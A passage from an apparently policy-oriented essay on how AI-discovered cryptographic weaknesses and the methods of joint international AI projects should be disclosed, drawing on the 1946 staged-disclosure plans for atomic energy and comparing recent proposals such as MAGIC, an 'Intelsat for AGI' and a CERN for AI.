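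Publication also let outsiders check the result, since anyone could run the HAWK code and see whether it recovered a key. The other finding that Anthropic published in July, an improved attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES, was much harder to confirm. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. If AI systems continue to produce results faster than their owners can check them, a project that keeps its results secret will have fewer people to catch errors.

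Anthropic said in July that researchers should consider what to do if a model found weaknesses that immediately affected real systems. It thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

### The lattice papers

The results Anthropic published in November concerned systems that people had already begun to use. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are hard to navigate without a key. NIST chose two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards for a time when quantum computers may be able to break older methods.

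On 16 November Anthropic shared its findings with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) described as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The US government also saw the results before publication, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and the panel released its assessment the same day.

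That assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), was mostly reassuring. The new attack needs a large quantum computer, and breaking the current standards with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than attacks that were already infeasible. The result matters because it shows that one way of enlarging these systems would add less security than experts had believed. Other findings in the collection strengthened the case for a different, less efficient family of lattice systems.

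The panel told defenders to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, to use the highest security level each application can support, and to design systems in which a scheme can be replaced quickly. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that breaking one is not enough to break the hybrid. Keegan Ryan's post on the blog of the security company Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), gave similar reassurance that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

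Publication was riskier here than with HAWK. The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, and the published papers give attackers a place to start. But attackers would still need a quantum computer that nobody has built, and defenders need years to develop and install alternatives, so early warning helps defenders more.

The two weeks before publication were long enough for the panel to prepare advice, but also for rumours to spread. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). The papers had nothing to do with RSA. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the false rumour was not one, but nobody could correct it while the real finding was secret. Other researchers may also have learned where to look from the true part of the rumour,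 that AI had made a discovery in cryptography.

CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried, as well as which ones they had broken. Engineers could then choose systems that had survived a serious attempt. But if a company listed nine of ten common systems as sound, attackers would know to study the tenth. A joint project might therefore have to delay the whole list until defenders had dealt with the weak system.

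### The unpublished discoveries

The question that Anthropic raised in July became urgent within months. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with US officials what to disclose about the weaknesses they had found in working cryptography, and when. VandeHei dates these private conversations to the summer. He reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power.

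Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public heard on 2 December, when the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two federal agencies, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and the companies' joint statement on 5 December did not name them either.

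Defenders could still act, because a replacement already existed. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, so an engineer can install them without knowing what is wrong with the old system. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It told them to remove several methods it had not approved for government use, without saying that anyone had broken them. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Large technology companies backed the faster switch in a joint statement, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

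Withholding the methods was probably right by the attacker-defender test, because defenders needed the warning much more than the mathematics. The training method that halves costs has no such replacement ready, so a joint project could not protect people from it by announcing that it exists.

But secrecy made the defenders' work harder. They could not tell which systems to replace first, and outside experts could not judge how serious the problem was. The same day that the three agencies played down the immediate danger, the NSA issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners could not find out whether the weaknesses affected the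 mathematics behind their signatures. Engineers following CIRG's advice had a similar problem. A common hybrid pairs a lattice scheme with an older elliptic-curve scheme, and they could not know whether the older scheme was still secure.

The secrecy may also end too soon. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third laboratory could well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The US deadlines for important government systems are 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. If a hostile laboratory rediscovers the weaknesses in 2028, many of those systems may still be vulnerable.

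Switching to new cryptography would not protect messages that had already been copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Publishing the methods after everyone has switched could therefore still expose old diplomatic cables or medical records, so the authorities might want to wait until those no longer matter.

The US government has apparently considered controlling the research as well as the results. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA might require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and demand a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such work. The agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies resist foreign spies targeting their technology and people, according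 to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). Clearances would make it harder for a spy to get the mathematics from an American researcher, but they would not stop a researcher in another country from working it out alone.

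## Staged disclosure in the atomic control plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body. Other governments needed some of the American secrets to judge the plan, and the new body would need many more to do its work. But the same information might help a government that joined in bad faith to build a bomb. The United States therefore proposed staged disclosure, which means releasing information in steps, each conditional on an agreed event such as ratification or working safeguards.

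Diplomats had already committed to proceeding in stages. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but said they would hold back practical applications until enforceable safeguards existed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that much of the information needed for industrial uses was also needed for weapons. The three governments asked for a United Nations commission that would work in stages, each creating enough confidence for the next. The Soviet Union agreed in December, mainly in return for a close tie between the commission and the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

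### The Atomic Development Authority

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Historians usually call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though its published title was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

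The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The consultants rejected a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to check each country's atomic industry. Power stations and bombs need the same mines and many of the same plants, so the inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended.

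This made cheating easier to spot. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. Uranium mining by anyone but the Authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The report also judged that nobody could hide an entire secret weapons programme, because it would need so many large and unusual facilities, from the mine to the bomb.

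The Authority would have been the atomic equivalent of a sole sanctioned AI project. It would also have had to know more than anyone else. The consultants wanted it to study explosives mainly so that it would be the first to learn if a new material became dangerous, and could then extend the controls to cover it.

The Authority's plants would be spread around the world. It could not defend them against the countries they stood in, but if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs. The consultants estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would warn the other countries, which would have that year to respond.

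### The disclosure schedule

The consultants sorted American secrets by who needed them and when. Members of the UN commission needed information first, to understand the peaceful uses of atomic energy, judge whether the safeguards would work, and compare the plan with alternatives. This required theory and general description but almost no practical know-how.

To find out how much this would give away, the consultants used a list that the army's bomb project had drawn up in December 1945. A committee of seven scientists had divided the project's secrets into three classes. It recommended releasing the first class at once and the second eventually, and keeping the third secret unless there was effective international control. The consultants found that the negotiators needed nothing from the third class. Much of what they needed was already public or in the first class, and the rest came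 to perhaps a third of the items in the second. The scientists had chosen the first two classes based on what would serve the United States if there were no international control, so the first disclosure would mostly bring forward releases that were in America's interest.

Once the Authority existed, it would need all the practical and theoretical information relevant to its current work. Its first job was to control raw materials, so it would first need what governments knew about finding and mining uranium. Every member country would have the same duty to share as the United States. The Authority would need some information before it took over a field, because nobody can plan a reactor without knowing how reactors work. Information about weapons design could wait until the charter allowed the Authority to study explosives.

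Acheson's letter of transmittal for the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) divided disclosure into four stages. The committee said that further study might suggest others.

| Event | What the United States would release | What it could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Governments discuss the plan at the UN and in their legislatures | What they need to judge whether the plan is workable | Most of the unpublished science, technical know-how and bomb design |
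| Governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Technical know-how and bomb design |
| The Authority is ready to start industrial production | Know-how for running the plants | Bomb design |
| The Authority is ready to do research on explosives | Bomb design | Nothing the Authority needs for its work |

Information given to national legislatures is close to public, so the first release had to be safe for almost anyone to read. Later releases would go to the Authority, which would recruit its staff from many countries. The consultants expected all atomic secrecy to end eventually. By then the Authority would control the uranium needed to use the secrets, which would limit the risk.

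Physical things would also change hands in stages, first raw materials, then industrial plants, and finally explosives. The letter did not say when the United States would stop making bombs or give up the ones it had.

### Knowledge and plant

The consultants could be generous with information because the American monopoly depended on physical assets as well as knowledge. Explaining atomic theory to a UN commission would not give away the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made bomb material, the laboratory at Los Alamos, or the stocks of uranium and finished bombs.

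The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged, in its section on the transition, that theory could save a rival time. The rival could skip methods that did not work, settle parts of a design sooner, and carry out several steps at once that it would otherwise have to do one after another.

They thought nobody could reliably say how much time this would save, because they did not know how far any rival had got. It might save no significant time, or "a year or so". Acheson's committee gave a similar figure. If a country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years, the first disclosure might shorten that by as much as a year, but it would make little difference to a country going more slowly.

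So in the worst case a rival would finish in four years instead of five. Most of that time would go on building plants and learning to run them, which the rival would have to do even if it were taught the theory. If the talks collapsed halfway through, the United States would still have its bombs and factories. The consultants wrote that America's favourable position would depend on "material things" and less and less on keeping other countries ignorant.

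The estimate could be wrong if the rival lacked technical knowledge more than it lacked factories. Engineers who are waiting for a plant to be finished gain little from learning a formula six months early, but if they still have to choose between two plant designs, learning which one works may save them a year.

Withholding information also had drawbacks. The consultants said the negotiators had to know the field well enough "to recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". A government that suspected gaps would have no reason to accept controls designed by the country keeping the secrets. If the United States released information to the Authority too cautiously, it might prevent the Authority "from ever coming to life". The Authority could not run reactors or notice their misuse without understanding how they worked.

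The consultants' own work had this problem. They had seen all the relevant facts, but admitted that they could not print them all for security reasons. For example, they wanted to keep thorium out of the reactors that countries would run under licence, but did not say why. Wu explains that they couldn't, because it was still secret that thorium in a reactor turns into a form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Foreign readers therefore could not check whether the rule was necessary or strict enough.

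### The argument over stages

According to Wu, the consultants had set out to describe a workable system and paid little attention to how the world would adopt it. They added the schedule because Acheson's committee insisted on a section about the transition.

Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee and a scientific adviser to President Truman, made the military argument for proceeding in stages. The United States was sending its soldiers home and had come to rely on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If America gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith, and the plan would continue only if other countries kept their promises. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages described as fully as possible so that Americans could see what position they would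 be in if another country broke its word.

The consultants agreed that the change had to come in steps, but they thought that writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics. They would have preferred the stages to emerge from the negotiations. They gave in and wrote the section on stages because they expected somebody else to write it if they refused.

Bush also thought that clear stages might help persuade other countries, perhaps because a definite schedule would make it easier to believe that America meant to give up its monopoly. If so, the finished section was too vague to help much, because it set out which information the Authority would need for each task but left the dates and most of the order to the negotiators.

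### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the UN. Congress, which was nervous about giving away atomic secrets, trusted him. Before his appointment went through, he assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards.

Baruch kept most of the plan for the Authority when he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he promised the commission the information it needed for "a reasonable understanding" of the proposals, but further disclosure would depend on ratification of the treaty. Once the Authority was created, the United States and the other members would give it the information it needed for its work.

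This timing was close to that in Acheson's letter, which had also held back the second release until governments set up the Authority. But the consultants had presented disclosure chiefly as something the Authority would need, and had warned against too little of it, while Baruch presented it as something other countries would receive after they signed. He also listed "full information" about producing atomic energy among the things that would follow once the controls were working and punishments were in place. An Authority that had to run reactors would need much of that information before its controls could work, so the plan depended on the promise to supply the information each stage required.

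Baruch's larger change was to enforcement. He wanted to set fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to protect an offender. He said that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. They accepted that their plan could only give a warning, and argued that no plan could offer complete security.

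### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws. International control would come afterwards.

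A second paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946), proposed two committees. One would recommend how countries should exchange scientific information, and the other would study how to ensure that they obeyed the ban. The committees would apparently have worked at the same time, so countries could have begun exchanging information before the controls were in place. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto.

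Under Baruch's plan, other countries would accept controls before America gave up its bombs. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, so America would give up its bombs first and everyone would work out the controls later. The side that moved first would have to trust the other to follow. Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of good will, and Soviet diplomats asked what guarantee they had that America would ever destroy its bombs.

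The Americans and their supporters said that countries should eliminate atomic weapons at the stage when safeguards "provided security for all participating states", but never said precisely what those safeguards would look like. The commission recommended that it should itself decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. But this was of little use without a test for completion, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to trust a commission in which America's supporters had a large majority.

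The commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft. The talks went on for almost three more years with little progress. The Soviet Union voted against the second report, and in 1948 it vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the negotiations that November.

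### What the United States released

The largest early disclosure came before any of these plans. Groves had asked Henry Smyth, a physicist at Princeton, to write a history of the bomb project. The War Department published it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a web page by the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI). The Smyth Report explained the basic science and described how the project worked.

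Officials had argued about whether to release the Smyth Report. Those in favour hoped to prevent wild speculation and to satisfy scientists who were pressing for full disclosure. Smyth also argued that citizens could not decide what to do about the bomb unless they understood it. Wu judges that the report did not contain enough to help a rival build one. That may be a little generous, since by the consultants' own reasoning even a general account could spare a rival some dead ends.

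During the negotiations, the United States gave the UN commission six volumes of scientific information between June and October 1946. The reprint, *The international control of atomic energy* (United States Representative to the Atomic Energy Commission of the United Nations, 1946), is 195 pages long and includes background information, a survey of beneficial uses and a bibliography. This disclosure fits the first of Acheson's four points. Governments never established the Authority, so the other three releases were never required.

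The commission's scientific committee relied mainly on the Smyth Report and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In October it said it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion "hypothetical and conditional", because the information was "limited and incomplete". The consultants had warned that a government might doubt the plan because it could not tell what was missing. But the complaint would also have been useful to a government that had already decided against the plan, and no outsider could tell whether the objection was sincere.

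Meanwhile, Congress tightened the rules at home by passing the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, about six weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act created a class of "restricted data", mostly about weapons and bomb material, and set penalties for passing it on to help a foreign country. It also forbade any exchange of information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had worked on the bomb with the United States and believed it had been promised continued cooperation.

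The Act left room for international control. Any treaty the United States ratified would override conflicting parts of the Act, so the later disclosures remained legally possible. But until the United States ratified such a treaty, American officials had little freedom to disclose more as a gesture of good faith. Wu suggests that the restrictions may have led other countries to doubt that America intended to give up its monopoly.

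Public opinion pushed in the same direction. In early 1946 news broke of a spy ring in Canada that had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union. Many Americans also believed there was a single "secret" of the bomb, which the government could keep or lose. Pollsters found less support for international control when their questions mentioned bomb secrets.

### Why the talks failed

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, draws on documents from Stalin's personal archive. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but Holloway doubts that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny America any political benefit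 from its monopoly, so it made sense for them to offer an alternative that sounded reasonable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up America's.

The same documents show some change in the Soviet position. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He may have done so to improve the Soviet Union's image, since Molotov had told him that the Americans were criticising the lack of any such proposal.

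Other writers put more of the blame on American choices. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, argued that Baruch's attack on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". The two sides spent their time on Security Council rules instead of inspection and ownership. Bechhoefer also thought the most fundamental disagreement was about when America would destroy its bombs. By January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States exposed, which may explain why American officials never gave details of the stage at which the bombs would be destroyed.

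Joseph Lieberman, whose history of the talks Wu often cites, criticised the United States for consulting Britain and Canada before it approached Moscow, which may have looked like a conspiracy. The plan would also have sent foreign officials into a country that feared foreign intrusion, in return for help with a technology that Soviet leaders knew they could develop in three or four years.

Wu's own explanation is that each side put its security first and neither could meet the other's minimum terms. American negotiators relied too much on a technically sound plan and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union might accept. They also overestimated how long they had. Bush and his colleague James Conant correctly estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but Groves thought twenty was more likely. Wu suspects that the longer estimates encouraged the Americans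 to insist on their own terms.

Disclosure seems to have been a secondary cause of the failure to reach agreement. The Soviets mainly objected to giving up the veto, admitting foreign managers and inspectors, and letting America keep its bombs in the meantime. The United States would not have removed any of these objections by handing over twelve volumes of science instead of six. If Holloway is right about Stalin, complete disclosure would only have helped the Soviet bomb programme.

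But secrecy did make suspicion harder to dispel. The Soviet government could cite missing information as a reason to doubt the plan, while American politicians could cite Soviet spying as a reason to release less. A more open approach might have worked better if it had come sooner. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war to head off an arms race, but he left office in September 1945 and his successors did not take up the idea. Stalin's crash programme had begun that August, so even Stimson's approach might have come too late.

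The schedule for releasing information was sensible, but it was never really tested because the negotiations broke down before anyone had to carry out its second step.

### Whether computing hardware could play the part of plant

The schedule for disclosing atomic information looked safe in theory because the knowledge was of little use without production plants. A joint AI project could adopt a similar schedule if outsiders who learned its methods still could not use them for lack of computing hardware.

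In some respects it does, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre as well as a good method. Suppose the joint project trains its best model on 80,000 chips in three months, and a covert project has hidden 100 of the same chips. The covert project would need 200 years to train the same model with the same method. If the joint project published a technique that halved the work, the covert project would still need 100 years. In this case the consultants' argument holds, and the joint project could publish the technique without much worry.

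If the covert project has hidden 10,000 chips, it would need two years with the old method and one year with the new one. A second improvement of the same size would cut this to six months. These figures ignore the practical difficulty of such long training runs, but they show how much depends on the number of chips the project has hidden. Publishing a single two-page paper would save the covert project one year out of two, whereas Acheson's committee was willing to give a rival one year out of five.

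Atomic theory could help a rival choose the right kind of plant, but the rival still had to build one and fill it with uranium. In AI, by contrast, a better method can directly replace hardware.

A rival in 1946 also faced years of construction. A covert AI project may already own a data centre, because companies and governments buy chips for ordinary purposes such as running chatbots or forecasting the weather. Such a project could start using a published method within days.

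This makes the hardware harder to control as well. The consultants thought their task manageable because atomic energy depended on uranium. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said it would be vastly more difficult if somebody could get the same energy from "clay or iron". Advanced chips fall somewhere between uranium and iron. They are much harder to make than iron, but they have so many lawful uses that owning them does not prove wrongdoing. An inspector at a data centre has to find out what the chips are being used for, and the Authority was meant to avoid such questions about purpose.

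Model weights do not fit the division between knowledge and plant. Like bomb material, they are produced by an expensive facility. But a project that gave away its weights would still have them, and everyone who received a copy could use it immediately.

For the same reason, spreading the facilities among member states would give less protection than it did in the atomic plan. The consultants expected that a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to build a useful number of weapons. A country that seized a data centre with the weights inside could start using the model the same day, unless the project could lock or erase the weights first. The other members might have copies too, which would preserve a balance among the members, but every extra copy would be another target for thieves.

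A joint AI project could still use a schedule like Acheson's if it put the hardware first, as the consultants put uranium first. Members would first declare and check their large data centres. Once they were confident that nobody had hidden enough chips to matter, the project could release training methods more widely. It would never need to release the weights, because members could use the model through structured access. The treaty would have to define "enough chips" and specify who decides, since the atomic negotiators never agreed on such a test. It would also have to lower the number as methods improved.

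American officials planned their stages on the assumption that the U.S. atomic monopoly would last for years, and several of them badly overestimated how long. AI companies have already made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a method that the project withholds during two years of inspections may be common knowledge before the inspections end.

The first stage would be delicate even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose the negotiators want to ban outside training above a certain amount of computation, and one government's laboratory has secretly found a method that halves the work. If that government says nothing, the others will set the limit twice as high as they should. They need to know how much the method saves, though not how it works. But every other laboratory would learn from that figure alone that such a method exists and is worth looking for. The physicist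 Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, likewise said of the Soviet bomb that it is always easier to do something a second time, even for people who know only that somebody has done it before.

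## What proposals for joint AI projects would publish

The American plan of 1946 set out which atomic secrets the United States would release at each stage. Recent proposals for joint AI projects are usually vaguer about disclosure, and they differ mainly because the projects have different aims. A project meant to contain dangerous AI has to keep its methods from people who might misuse them, one meant to catch up with the leading companies needs to keep trade secrets, and one meant to spread power over AI has to release its work freely.

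### Projects to contain dangerous AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest terms. MAGIC would be the only project permitted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and sign non-disclosure agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left.

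All research would need thorough vetting before other researchers saw it, even those in member countries, since a safety technique might also make the largest models more capable. The proposal doesn't specify who would do the vetting or what test they would use. Member states would mostly receive the products of the research. MAGIC would start with narrow systems for scientific tasks such as finding medical treatments, and would share the results equally among members after checking that they were safe. A member country might therefore get a new drug years before its computer scientists learned how MAGIC had trained the model that found it.

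Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. The example is weaker than it looks, because spies passed the secret to the Soviet Union. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists several Soviet spies on the project and calls Klaus Fuchs, who held British citizenship, perhaps the most important.

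Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it. Citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they describe a looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each choose their own scientific direction. Its scientists could check one another's work more easily, but any method they exchanged could leak from several places instead of one.

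The most detailed voting rules are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that describes its own specifics as almost certainly wrong in places. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with the United States and eight allies as founding members. The project would own its models and other intellectual property and would have no duty to publish research. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, passing intellectual property rights to a company, and other "major" decisions would need two-thirds.

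Publishing a research paper is not on that list. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide alone whether to publish a method that halves the cost of training, but it would need other countries' support to release a model. Some research results seem to need the stricter rule more than models do, because a good training method can stay useful to a covert project for longer than any one model.

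The rule for major decisions also comes in two versions. In the main text, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to block a release of the weights under either version. The eight other founders would have 15% between them, and another 10% would go to countries that respect the limits on training. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, which could not vote. If companies bought all of that 23% and the treaty counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77) and could release the weights without anyone else's consent. Under the version in the main text, it would still need the agreement of five other founders.

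Brundage also wants to contain dangerous AI but is warier of secrecy. His global CERN for AI would first protect its weights at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It would also try dividing its algorithmic insights among different groups, so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He suggests testing this division before relying on it, because too much of it might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Scientists from around the world could study how the best models work internally (interpretability research), either on site or through a specially designed API, which lets outside software use a model remotely.

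In Brundage's plan, wider release would come after work on security and safety. The project might offer limited remote access to its best model and freer access to weaker ones, place some models in secure data centres abroad, and perhaps make some weaker models open source. The order resembles Acheson's atomic schedule, except that Acheson tied each release to an event. Brundage also leaves open which technologies would be free to all and which ones companies could sell.

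Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries got different amounts of technology depending on what they paid. The US government would probably make the main decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Users in member countries could use the model through an API. Alternatively, the project could send the model's weights to licensed organisations in each country, and inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to have dangerous abilities. Belfield likens this to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection.

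His most unusual suggestion is to show some safety evidence to adversaries. The project could give a rival government redacted versions of its risk assessments and evaluations, and perhaps tell it when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use. The rival might then worry less about a surprise attack, without learning how to build the model. Redaction limits this reassurance, because a suspicious government would wonder what had been removed, as the Soviet scientist did in 1946. But partial evidence could still help if the rival had another way to check it, such as satellite pictures of data centres.

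A project to contain dangerous AI has a strong reason to hide how its models work and a fairly strong reason to reveal what it is doing with them. MAGIC's terms address only the reason for secrecy. Belfield adds that secrecy helped cause Cold War panics such as the supposed "missile gap", because few people could challenge the claims behind them.

### Projects to catch up with the leaders

Some advocates worry more about having no model of their own than about a dangerous model escaping. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI talent but too little money and hardware to stay at the frontier alone. Research findings "could be regularly shared among members", but the proposal doesn't require this. The founding members would decide whether to license the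 models, run them centrally for members, release them openly, or combine these options. The paper assumes licensing for illustration.

The proposals are more definite about trade secrets. Leading laboratories rely on trade secrets more than on patents, because a patent would reveal technical information. The partnership's agreement would therefore have to protect secrets that members already own and provide for sharing the ones they develop together.

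Their figures for computing power show why secrecy matters to a project that is behind. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5%, a ratio of 15 to 1. If European scientists found a way to train models with a third of the usual computation and kept it secret, the gap would in effect shrink to 5 to 1. If they published it, AI would become cheaper worldwide, but American companies would use the method too and the gap would stay at 15 to 1.

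Secrecy could also make it harder for the partnership to recruit. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers who dislike the opacity of corporate laboratories, but some of those researchers will want to publish, and sharing findings with a dozen governments may not satisfy them. They also expect members with different interests to struggle to agree to withhold everything. That is plausible, since a country without its own AI company may gain more from free release than from a shared secret.

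The value of a joint project's secrets depends on how advanced its work is. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused. If it did stay behind, those companies would already know most of what it was hiding, and its secrecy would mainly hold back other countries trying to catch up.

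*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory costing €30–35 billion over three years. Its work would be divided into two security tiers, the lower with SL1 or SL2 protection and the upper with SL3 or SL4.

The upper tier would hold models whose capabilities passed the laboratory's risk thresholds and some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering. The report also recommends SL3 protection for algorithmic improvements. The lower tier would hold all other research, which could include interpretability and practical applications. The report acknowledges that the upper tier might need SL5 as the laboratory's models became more powerful.

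The upper tier would also house a unit called RAID, for Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure. It would examine dangerous abilities in frontier models, collect reports of threats from companies and other outsiders, and pass each warning to a body that could act on it. A report of an AI-enabled cyberattack, for instance, would go to the EU's cybersecurity agency. RAID would be independent of regulators so that companies would not fear reporting their own problems. RAID is the closest any of these plans comes to a working procedure for disclosing dangers. It would warn governments and specialists first, though, and the public might hear much later or not at all.

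It is unclear how open the lower tier would be. Juijn and colleagues suggest giving new member countries easy access to it, and private companies "partnered access". But if the laboratory published everything in the lower tier, nobody would need to join to read it. In a later article for the think tank, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Juijn's co-authors Reddel and Pataki describe making data sets and research available to participating companies and countries. Some of the "open" research might therefore be available only to members.

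If companies released the weights of frontier models openly, the laboratory would build on those models. If new models could help people make biological weapons, it would develop closed models in the upper tier. In 2024 the proposal described existing models as probably safe to leave open. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview make closed weights look more likely for the best models.

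A follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), leaves ultimate control with the member countries. Two independent boards of experts would advise them, one on whether the work served the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models.

### A project to spread power

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI models and data sets, wants a joint project to release its models to everyone. *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), LAION's petition on openPetition, calls for an international, publicly funded facility with 100,000 AI chips to train open-source foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other people can adapt. The facility would be democratically governed, according to Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023). The petition gathered 3,627 signatures.

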